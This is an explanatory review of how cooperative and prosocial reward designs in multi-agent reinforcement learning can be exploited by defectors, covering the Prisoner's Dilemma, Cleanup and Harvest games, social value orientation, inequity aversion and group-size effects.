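# Exploitability of cooperative policies and homogeneous populations in multi-agent reinforcement learning

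## What does it mean to exploit a cooperative policy?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, an agent observes part of that environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. A reward t steps away is usually multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The other agents are called *co-players*, whether they are friendly, hostile or still learning. They make the problem harder because a change in a co-player's policy changes the world the agent has been learning about.

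*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards are related. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. A *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive game in which all players do better if all cooperate, but each gains by defecting or fears being the only one to cooperate.

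Agents that learn to maximize only their own reward tend to do badly in social dilemmas, and a common remedy is to change that reward. *Extrinsic reward* comes from the game, such as one point per apple. *Intrinsic reward* is an extra term that the designer adds, such as a share of what others earn or a penalty for earning more than they do. Designers often train the resulting agents in *self-play*, where an agent's co-players are copies of itself, or among agents with the same extra term. Such groups can cooperate very well, but when they meet a co-player without the extra term, they may keep giving while it takes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, called their own guilt-driven agents "quite exploitable".

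### Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game in which a cooperative policy can be exploited. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward; if both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. Here, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

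Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the inequalities that make such a game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), or taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). There must also be at least one motive to defect. *Greed* is the motive when defecting on a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it (T > R). *Fear* is the motive when a player who expects defection does better to defect as well (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, with a greed of T − R = 2 and a fear of P − S = 1. Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

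Now the same two agents play ten rounds. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates whatever its co-player does. A *conditional cooperator* cooperates with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
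| Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Defector | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defector | 9 | 14 |
| Defector | Defector | 10 | 10 |

Against the defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5 and defects from then on, so each side earns one point in each of the remaining nine rounds. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat agents both earn 30 when they play among themselves, so their scores differ only when they play a defector.

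The table also shows why a selfish partner would treat the two policies differently. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given set of co-players. The best response to the unconditional cooperator is to defect every round, which earns 50 points. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns only 14, less than half of what constant cooperation would earn. The best response to tit-for-tat in a game of exactly ten rounds is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 32 points and leaves tit-for-tat with 27, so a partner that knows when the game ends can still exploit tit-for-tat slightly.

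Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give four reasons for tit-for-tat's popularity. It avoids exploitation by defectors while still gaining from cooperators, it cooperates with other conditional cooperators, it allows a return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and it is simple enough to explain that a partner can see that cheating will not benefit them. However, the return to cooperation depends on the partner. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another mistake or some forgiveness ends the alternation. Tit-for-tat also needs memory because, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, a policy based only on the current state of the game cannot reward past cooperation if that state holds no record of it.

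### From single moves to whole policies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single action. In most situations of interest, an agent cooperates or defects through hundreds of small actions that mean little individually. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated cooperation and defection as properties of policies. They defined a *sequential social dilemma* as a game that unfolds over time, together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones. R, P, S and T are the average returns over a whole episode when two cooperative policies, two defecting policies, or one of each play together. If those four numbers satisfy the inequalities above from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

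The experimenter still has to decide which policies count as cooperators and which as defectors. Leibo and colleagues studied a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can fire beams at each other. A player hit twice drops out for a while, leaving the apples to its rival. The researchers measured a policy's aggression by how often it fired. They classed policies trained with plentiful apples and short absences as cooperators, and those trained with few apples and long absences as defectors. When the inequalities held, the resulting game was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. But aggression varies by degree, so the experimenter has to choose where to separate the two sets, and some policies fall in neither.

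When cooperation and defection are whole policies, agents must learn *how* to defect as well as whether to, and one policy can be harder to learn than the other. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples peacefully, and Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks defected more. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together, so cooperation is the harder skill, and larger networks defected less. A cooperative policy may therefore escape exploitation for a while just because its co-players have not yet learned how to exploit it.

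### Cleanup, Harvest and the Schelling diagram

Much of the research on exploitable cooperators uses two five-player grid-world games, whose rules Hughes and colleagues describe in detail. In both games, each apple is worth one point and each player sees only a 15-by-15-square window around itself.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field, but their growth rate depends on a river elsewhere on the map. The rate falls linearly as waste builds up in the river, and no apples grow once waste covers 40 per cent of it. Every episode starts just past that point, so someone must leave the field and clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no direct reward. This is a public goods dilemma, in which a few agents work to provide something everybody shares, and each agent is tempted to stay among the apples while others clean.

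In *Harvest*, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. At each step the chance of regrowth is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. The expected wait for the first three cases is 20, 50 and 200 steps, in an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that takes every apple in a patch gains a quick reward but destroys the patch for everyone. This is a commons dilemma, where cooperating means leaving some apples unpicked. Players in both games also have a fining beam, which takes one point from the user and 50 from the target.

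A two-by-two payoff table can't show the payoffs of a five-player game, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis gives x, the number of *other* players who cooperate. The curve C(x) gives the average return of a player who cooperates, and D(x) gives the average return of a player who defects. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, read the diagram by comparing the heights of the two curves at a given x. The game has fear if D(x) is higher at the left, where few others cooperate, and greed if it is higher at the right, where most do.

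For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the diagram has only two positions. At the left, with no other cooperator, C(0) = 0 and D(0) = 1, and the gap of 1 is the fear. At the right, with one other cooperator, C(1) = 3 and D(1) = 5, and the gap of 2 is the greed.

The diagram also shows what happens when one member of a fully cooperative group of N starts defecting. Before the change, everyone earns C(N − 1). Afterwards, the defector earns D(N − 1), and each remaining cooperator earns C(N − 2) because they have one fewer cooperating co-player. In the two-player example, the defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 per round and the cooperator loses 3 − 0 = 3. Over ten rounds, the defector gains 20 and the cooperator loses 30, as in the table.

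Nobody can work out the curves by hand for games like Cleanup, so experimenters measure them. Hughes and colleagues made defectors in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In *SocialJax*, a fast re-implementation of these and other games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead used agents trained on the group's common reward as cooperators and agents trained on their individual rewards as defectors. They averaged the results over 30 episodes.

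In their version of Cleanup, the motive to defect was greed, since a defector could live off the others' cleaning as long as at least three of them cleaned. In their open-field version of Harvest, the motive was fear, since an agent did better to hold back if all the others did, but better to defect if some of them defected. Yet even a single defector badly damaged everyone else's return, because it took the last apple in a patch, and the cooperators, which had learned to leave plenty, held back even more in its presence. In a version with two separate rooms, it took more than one defector to do comparable damage, since a lone defector that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

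However, the Schelling diagrams for Harvest and Cleanup depend on the exact rules and on the policies chosen. For *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues added hidden rules to both games and used language models as players, instructing each to care either for the group or only for itself. In their Harvest, defection paid more at every value of x, so the game had both greed and fear. Their Cleanup had greed but no fear, because a lone cleaner among defectors still earned more than a defector in a group where nobody cleaned. The curves are also averages over the defectors that the experimenters happened to have, so a co-player trained specifically against the cooperators might take more than the diagram suggests.

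### Why the zero-sum measure does not fit

"Exploitability" already has an exact meaning in the theory of two-player zero-sum games such as poker, but that meaning gives the wrong answer for cooperative policies. Each zero-sum game has a *value*, the most a player can guarantee itself against any opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the gap between that value and the strategy's worst-case payoff. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents an algorithm for board games and poker, uses an equivalent measure, the average of the payoffs that each player would get from a best response to the other. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) describes exploitability intuitively as the distance of a pair of strategies from a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching strategy alone. Minimising this distance makes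 sense in a zero-sum game, because a player at distance zero cannot lose on average to anybody.

In the ten-round example, the most an agent can guarantee itself is 10 points, by always defecting. The worst-case gap is therefore 10 for the unconditional cooperator, which can end with 0, and 1 for tit-for-tat, which can end with 9. The permanent defector has a gap of 0, so it is ideal by this measure, even though two defectors earn 10 points each and two cooperators earn 30 each. Measuring how much a player could gain by switching strategies gives the same order: 20 points in a pair of unconditional cooperators, 2 in a pair of tit-for-tat agents and 0 in a pair of defectors. *Student of Games* itself warns that equilibrium guarantees mean less outside two-player zero-sum games.

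The exploitability of a cooperative policy has two parts: how much a co-player can gain by ceasing to cooperate, and how much the cooperator then loses. These amounts are equal in a zero-sum game but can differ in a social dilemma. When a defector meets the unconditional cooperator, the defector gains 20 points over mutual cooperation and the cooperator loses 30, so the pair's total falls from 60 to 50.

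The size of the loss depends on the baseline. Tit-for-tat earns 9 points against a constant defector, 21 fewer than under mutual cooperation, but no policy could earn 30 from that partner. Defecting from the start would earn 10, so tit-for-tat loses 1 point by cooperating first, while an unconditional cooperator loses all 10.

A co-player can harm a cooperator even when defecting lowers its own payoff. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma more narrowly than Leibo and colleagues do, as a game in which a partner can always profit by exploiting a committed cooperator. Their definition excludes Stag Hunt. In the version that Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators earn 4 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator earns 3 and leaves it with 0. No selfish and well-informed co-player would defect on a cooperator there, but one that is badly trained, mistaken or playing safe in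 case its partner defects might. The open-field Harvest in *SocialJax* has the same payoff pattern. A test that looks only for profitable defection would pass a policy that is badly harmed by unprofitable defection.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a robust cooperator as an agent that stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative, and sets the goal of combining that robustness with high collective welfare. Without the welfare requirement, an agent that always defects would also qualify.

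### Three failures that go by one name

Researchers use "fragile" or "exploitable" cooperation to refer to at least three different problems. These can occur together or separately, and fixing one can cause another.

**A policy loses to a defector.** The unconditional cooperator, which scores 0 points, is the pure case. The cooperator's own return measures the loss, and cooperation may well survive while that return falls. Guo, Fang and colleagues put five different language models into one group in Cleanup. The agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that some others hardly cleaned, but it kept cleaning. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. Claude earned far less than it did in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In a game with greed and no fear, this persistence is not foolish, since a lone cleaner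 does better than it would if nobody cleaned.

**A group's cooperation collapses when a defector joins.** The measure is the collective return (the total extrinsic reward of all agents) or the state of the shared resource. Suppose five agents in a commons all follow a rule like tit-for-tat, holding back while the others do and grabbing as soon as anyone grabs. Each is well protected against being exploited, but one defector is enough to make all five grab and exhaust the apples. In the mixed Harvest group of Guo, Fang and colleagues, Claude's agent stopped leaving apples to regrow after concluding that the others were taking them. Its return dropped to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as early as in those models' own uniform teams. That group had four over-harvesters and one agent that began with restraint, so it shows a lone cooperator failing to sustain cooperation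 in a group, which is a harder task than withstanding a lone defector. The comparison with the uniform Claude team is also loose because Claude's new co-players were less skilled at the game and the results cover only three sampled sets of maps and rules.

**A population does well only among its own members.** This can happen without a defector. For example, agents might open with one defection and one cooperation as a handshake, then cooperate for good with any partner that opened the same way and defect against all others. Two of them earn 28 points each over ten rounds, nearly the full 30. Against a constant defector, one of them earns 9 and concedes 14, exactly like tit-for-tat, so it passes the test for exploitability. But it fails to cooperate with tit-for-tat, a willing partner. Tit-for-tat answers the opening defection with a defection, so the handshake fails, and the handshake agent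 finishes with 17 points to tit-for-tat's 12. Learned conventions can have the same effect without anyone designing them. Hughes and colleagues warned that agents trained on a group reward overfit to their co-players, and Du and colleagues list both flexibility towards unfamiliar conventions and resistance to exploitation among the things an agent needs when it meets strangers.

These failures require different tests. Pairing a single cooperator with a defector shows how much that policy loses. Adding a defector to a whole group and measuring the group's total return shows whether cooperation collapses. Pairing members of a population with unfamiliar but cooperative partners shows whether they cooperate only with each other.

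### Uniform and mixed populations

A *homogeneous* population is a set of agents that share the same reward settings or have nearly the same policies. A *heterogeneous* population has agents that differ in reward settings or policies, so each meets varied co-players. Reward settings and policies can vary separately, so a population can be homogeneous in one and heterogeneous in the other.

Agents with identical reward settings may behave quite differently. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents, all with the same penalty for earning more than others, and in Cleanup only two of the five became regular cleaners. Agents with different rewards can also learn nearly the same policy. For example, a selfish agent and a generous one will both learn to cooperate through most of the game if each trains against tit-for-tat.

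Whether agents share a policy network affects how similar their policies become. Guo, Shi and colleagues compare a single network shared by all agents with a separate network for each. Sharing speeds up training, but separate networks keep the agents' policies distinct and stop the group from settling on one convention.

Experiments on "mixed" groups therefore differ in what they mix. In the arena of Guo, Fang and colleagues, five language models received the same instructions and earned points only for their own apples, so only the model, and with it the policy, varied. Other researchers use one learning algorithm but give agents different intrinsic rewards, and the agents' policies may diverge during training.

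## Which ways of caring about others leave an agent open to defectors?

A reward for other agents' welfare has to specify whose welfare counts and how much. That choice largely determines how the agent treats a defector, as the running Prisoner's Dilemma shows (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). The calculations below assume that the agent knows its co-player's move in each round and picks the move that scores best under its modified reward. The formulas come from published papers, but the numbers for this game were calculated for this report.

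### Maximising the sum

The simplest change replaces the agent's own reward with the total reward of all players. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 5. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5 (0 for the agent, 5 for the defector) and defecting gives 2. The agent therefore cooperates either way. Over ten rounds, a permanent defector takes all 50 points. This still scores higher under the agent's objective than mutual defection, which would total only 20, because the objective depends only on the total, regardless of who receives it.

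Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, ran a similar test in a small four-player version of Cleanup. They trained one agent to maximise the group's reward alongside three learners that maximised their own. Four selfish learners earn almost nothing in this game. The mixed group did much better, but the agent maximising the group's reward did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

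### Weighing others by a fixed angle

A designer can instead give others' rewards a chosen weight. Social Value Orientation (SVO), a concept from social psychology, expresses the weight as an angle θ. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a linear version:

modified reward = own reward × cos θ + others' mean reward × sin θ

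An agent at 0° is selfish, and one at 90° counts only what others earn. With two players, 45° leads to the same choices as maximising the sum of everyone's rewards. With five players, maximising that sum corresponds to about 76°, because the formula averages the other four players' rewards instead of adding them.

Against a cooperator, the agent compares 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ for cooperating with 5 cos θ for defecting, and cooperates if tan θ is above 2/3 (θ above 33.7°). Against a defector, it compares 5 sin θ for cooperating with cos θ + sin θ for defecting, and cooperates if tan θ is above 1/4 (θ above 14.0°). So the agent always defects below 14.0° and always cooperates above 33.7°. Between those angles it cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, which is the opposite of what a designer would want, so no angle makes it cooperate only with cooperators.

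This happens because a linear rule favors cooperation most where the agent gives up the least reward for each point its partner gains. When the agent cooperates with a cooperator, it loses 2 points and its partner gains 3. When it cooperates with a defector, it loses only 1 point and its partner gains 4, so the rule favors cooperating with the defector more strongly.

Other payoffs reverse this. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, cooperating with a cooperator costs 1 and gives 3, while cooperating with a defector costs 2 and gives 2. The thresholds are now 18.4° and 45°, and an agent between them cooperates with cooperators only. In general, such a range requires that

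(T − R)/(R − S) does not exceed (P − S)/(T − P).

Each side of the condition is the number of points the agent gives up for each point its partner gains, where the partner is a cooperator on the left and a defector on the right. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition reduces to the requirement that greed (T − R) must not exceed fear (P − S), because R − S is fear plus (R − P), and T − P is greed plus (R − P). If greed and fear are equal, the two thresholds are equal and the agent's choice doesn't depend on what its partner does.

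This two-player rule does not hold exactly in larger groups, but it suggests that a fixed angle is riskiest in games like Cleanup, where greed is the main motive to defect. Even when a game has a suitable range of angles, the designer has to know the payoffs well enough to choose an angle within it.

### Guilt and envy

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different formula in 1999, in which an agent dislikes gaps between its own reward and other people's. Hughes and colleagues built their agents on it. For agent i among N players, the utility is

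Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others, or *envy*, and β sets the penalty for earning more, or *guilt*.

With two players, the guilt term makes an agent care about its partner's reward only while the agent is ahead. When it is ahead, its utility is (1 − β) times its own reward plus β times its partner's. When it is behind, the guilt term is zero and the agent is selfish. Envy gives a negative weight to the reward of anyone who is ahead of the agent.

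Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5 − 5β, so the agent cooperates if β is above 0.4 and is indifferent at exactly 0.4. Against a defector, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0 − 5α, so it defects whatever the values of α and β. Guilt can therefore produce conditional cooperation in this game, which no SVO angle can do.

| Objective | Cooperator: value of cooperating / defecting | Defector: value of cooperating / defecting | Result |
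|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Always defects |
| Sum of rewards | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 | Always cooperates |
| SVO of 25° | 4.0 / 4.5 | 2.1 / 1.3 | Cooperates only with the defector |
| Guilt of 0.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / 1 | Cooperates only with the cooperator |
| Envy of 0.5 | 3 / 5 | −2.5 / 1 | Always defects |

Agents with a guilt weight are better protected against a defector than agents with a high SVO, but their cooperation is easier to break. Two agents with a guilt weight of 0.5 are in effect playing a Stag Hunt, in which each gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Neither gains by defecting on a cooperator, but each still does better to defect if the other defects, so mutual defection is as stable as mutual cooperation. Each agent will cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least two-thirds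 likely to do so. If the agents also have an envy weight of 0.5, the required probability rises to 87.5 per cent. Two agents with an SVO above 33.7° cooperate whatever they expect their partner to do.

### A conditional preference is not a conditional policy

By this calculation, guilty agents should be hard to exploit, yet Hughes and colleagues found theirs exploitable. One reason is that the calculation assumes the agent knows its partner's move, whereas a real agent has to act before seeing it. Even if the agent recognised a permanent defector after one round, it would do no better than tit-for-tat.

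In Cleanup the delay is longer, because an agent cleans long before anyone eats the resulting apples. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of the agents' rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less, and let each agent observe everyone's total. The totals include only rewards already earned, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that relying on these rather than on predicted rewards is a weakness.

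The running totals also explain why the guilt weight could be only 0.05, far below the 0.4 calculated above. An apple stays in the total for many steps, and the agent is penalised at each one. If the total fades by 5 per cent a step, a lead of one apple has the same effect as a full one-apple lead lasting 20 steps, so the penalties add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

The agent may also never have met a defector during training. An intrinsic reward affects a policy only through training, and only the situations that come up there give the agent practice. If every co-player cooperates, the agent doesn't practise responding to defection. After training, it could then behave just like an unconditional cooperator, even though its reward function would favour defecting back. Madhushani and colleagues make the related point that unfamiliar co-players may behave in ways outside an agent's training experience.

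### The case for prosocial rewards

If linear concern for others is so easy to exploit, why use it? The best argument comes from the Stag Hunt, in which two players choose between hunting a stag together and foraging alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent the reward

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

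where w = 0 is selfish and w = 0.5 weighs both players equally. This is linear SVO in another form, with tan θ = w/(1 − w).

In their *generalized Stag Hunt*, hunting together has the highest payoff, hunting alone has the lowest, and foraging is safe. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the better action given that belief, and updates it after seeing the partner's action. The agents end up hunting together if both start out confident enough, and foraging if neither does. For example, suppose the payoffs are 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone. A selfish agent hunts only if it believes its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. For an agent with w = 0.5, the threshold is 37.5 per cent, because it also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone.

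Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's w enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If w is high enough, one prosocial player is sufficient, because both players prefer joint hunting and each gains by hunting when the other is likely to hunt. A designer who cares only about one agent's long-run reward may therefore do best to make that agent prosocial. In their simulations of the two-player matrix game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

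The agent with w = 0.5 also resists exploitation in this game. When its partner always forages, hunting alone would hurt the agent without helping the partner, so the agent forages too. This fits the rule above, since a Stag Hunt has fear but no greed.

The result weakens in larger groups and harder environments. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a star-shaped network, in which a central agent plays with each of the others, and found that making the central agent prosocial helped a great deal. When all the agents played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the payoff depended on whichever member worked least, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

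In a grid-world Stag Hunt where the stag chases the nearest player, one prosocial agent made little difference, because early in training the player being chased tended to run into the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

The argument fails outright when there is greed. Although a partner learns to hunt alongside a committed hunter, it learns to defect alongside an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and suggest conditional cooperation for such cases. They add that the agent would do better to be selfish if its partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt.

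### Newer preference designs

Later designs are meant to make agents' concern for others fairer, more realistic or more selective. Of the three below, only the last was tested against defectors.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula. They posted the paper online in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference reference. For two players with non-negative rewards, the utility is

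(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own reward. At ρ = 1 this is a plain weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal outcomes more.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents with identical settings in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. Pairs that maximised the sum of rewards always split into one cleaner and one free rider. Wei and colleagues did not test their agents against an added defector, and they note that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

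Their Cleanup settings were a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. In a single round of the running Prisoner's Dilemma, these narrowly produce conditional cooperation, because defecting against a defector is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 0.84. However, the design applies the formula to total future reward. Over ten rounds without discounting, the best reply to a permanent defector is to cooperate in eight, which leaves the agent with 2 points and the defector with 42. Under the formula, a very unequal split can be best as long as the agent keeps a little for itself.

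All the formulas so far require agents to know one another's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward, then applies it to what others observe and do to estimate how well they are doing. It uses these estimates in a standard preference such as SVO, inequity aversion or simple benevolence. Simple benevolence adds a multiple of others' average outcome to the agent's own reward.

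Their five-agent Cleanup results show that benevolent agents can exploit even one another. Benevolent agents that could see others' true rewards collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. With inequity aversion, self-referenced estimates and a forecast of what each agent was about to earn, the group collected 1,353 apples and the poorest agent got about 250. The forecast mattered because an agent that has just been cleaning looks poor, although apples will soon grow for it. When agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, as in the original Cleanup, agents in this version earned nothing unless they had memory.

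Mohamed and colleagues did not test their agents against defectors. All agents in a run trained together with the same kind of preference, and the only mixed groups contained agents that valued apples differently. Their method changes how an agent estimates others' rewards but not how much weight it gives them, so a benevolent agent would still have the same reason to work for a defector.

Kong and colleagues make an agent's concern for a co-player depend on how that co-player behaves. Their agent, LASE, gives away part of its reward as gifts. To set a co-player's share, it estimates its own future reward given the action the co-player just took, and compares this with the average over the actions the co-player might have taken. The better the action is for LASE, the larger the gift, and a worse-than-average action earns nothing.

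In one test, a LASE agent played Cleanup with three scripted co-players: one that always cleaned, a defector that always went for apples, and one that acted at random. The agent gave a larger share to the cleaner than to the defector. In another test, three selfish learners replaced the scripted players. LASE's gifts induced one of them to clean, while the other three agents, including LASE, collected apples. The group did about as well as the one with the sum-maximising agent, without LASE having to do all the cleaning.

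These are real tests against uncooperative co-players, but the scripted defector could not adapt, and a more calculating partner might do better. LASE gives gifts for actions that are better for it than it expected, so a fully predictable cooperator gets none. Kong and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. If a LASE agent always cooperates in this game and correctly predicts how often its partner will, their formula implies that a partner that always cooperates earns 1 point a round, and one that always defects earns 1.2. A partner that cooperates at random 40 per cent of the time earns 1.36, because each cooperative move brings a gift of 0.6, and the LASE agent is left with 0.04. LASE could earn 0.19 by defecting against this partner, so further training might teach it to defect, which would end both the exploitation and the cooperation.

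## How many guilty or envious agents does a group need to keep cooperating?

Guilt restrains an agent only when that agent is ahead of someone, so a lone guilty agent among selfish ones may never have a reason to cooperate. Fewer envious agents can be enough if they can punish, because punishment reduces what selfish co-players gain by defecting. Hughes and colleagues tested both preferences in groups of five and found opposite results in Cleanup and Harvest.

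### The experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

The agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). An actor-critic agent learns a policy and an estimate of the reward it can expect. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the agent estimated. Each agent learned separately, from experience that 24 copies of it gathered in parallel games.

Hughes and colleagues calculated the envy and guilt penalties from the running totals described earlier. Agent j's total at step t is

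eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where rⱼ(t) is its game reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ adjusts how fast old rewards fade. After trying a range of weights, they got their strongest results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt.

Agents with neither a guilt nor an envy penalty failed to cooperate in both games. In Cleanup, five guilty agents earned a large collective return with only two cleaning regularly, but envy did not bring a similar improvement. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce a guilt penalty because it makes apples grow for others to eat. An envious agent can fine free riders, but this doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

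In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the apples last, because it fined agents that took too many. Each fine cancels the value of 51 apples, so the group lost much of what it had saved.

Guilt is a poor guide in Harvest because the harm done by picking an apple depends on the arrangement of the apples around it, which changes quickly. A simpler problem is that if all the agents overpick at the same rate, no agent is ahead, so none is penalized. Wei and colleagues found something like this in their Harvest experiment, where inequity-averse agents shared the apples very equally but had almost none left by the end of the episode.

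Hughes and colleagues then delayed the intrinsic reward, so the penalty came some time after the behaviour that caused it. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion helps largely by penalising a selfish action immediately, whereas the action's effect on the apple supply appears much later. A group therefore needs enough agents with the right preference, and those agents need to find out promptly who is ahead.

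### Other group sizes

Mohamed and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with a newer learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), and agents that could see the whole map. In Cleanup, five inequity-averse agents earned a total of 964 points, compared with 248 for five selfish ones. Inequity-averse groups of three earned 820 points and groups of seven earned 345. Earnings per agent therefore fell from about 273 points in groups of three to 193 in groups of five and 49 in groups of seven, even though the researchers tuned the weights for each group size. They suggest that a larger group gives each agent more co-players to fall behind, but they did not isolate the cause.

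They also found that too much guilt is harmful. Under a strong guilt penalty, the agents stopped eating altogether, because eating put them ahead of whoever was cleaning.

The Harvest result did not carry over. Seven inequity-averse agents finished with −1,935 points on average, while seven selfish ones earned 211. Only fines can push the total below zero, so the agents must have been fining one another. The runs varied widely (the 95 per cent interval is ±4,576), and the map and algorithm differed from the original. Still, having seven agents with a reason to fine is very different from having one, and adding more enforcers may lead to mutual retaliation instead of policing.

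### A critical share of guilty agents

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d greater than c, however many agents cooperate. If x of N agents cooperate, the average payoff is

d − (d − c)x/N

so a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)x/N. With a guilt weight of α, its payoff falls to

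d − α(d − c)x/N

A cooperator is never ahead of the average, so guilt leaves its payoff at c. Cooperating is better when c exceeds the guilty defector's payoff, which simplifies to

x/N > 1/α

The appendix uses α for guilt, while the paper's main text and the utility function given earlier use β.

With a guilt weight of 2, cooperation sustains itself once more than half the group cooperates. With a weight of 1.25, more than 80 per cent must cooperate. With a weight of 1 or less, no share is large enough. As explained earlier, the running totals multiply the weight by 1/(1 − γλ) if agents earn at steady rates, so a weight of 0.05 can still work. If the totals fade by 2 per cent a step, they multiply the weight by 50, giving an effective weight of 2.5 and a critical share of 40 per cent. With the 5 per cent fade of the earlier example, the effective weight is exactly 1, and guilt cannot sustain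 cooperation even if every agent has it. The number of guilty agents a group needs can therefore depend heavily on how fast the totals fade, which is set separately from the guilt weight.

A defector without guilt still earns d at every value of x, so it always does better than a cooperator in the short term, but its presence doesn't necessarily end cooperation. With an effective weight of 2, almost half of a large group could be selfish and the guilty members would still prefer to cooperate, so they would support the free riders indefinitely. Under the formula, the group must be nearly uniform only if the effective weight is barely above 1.

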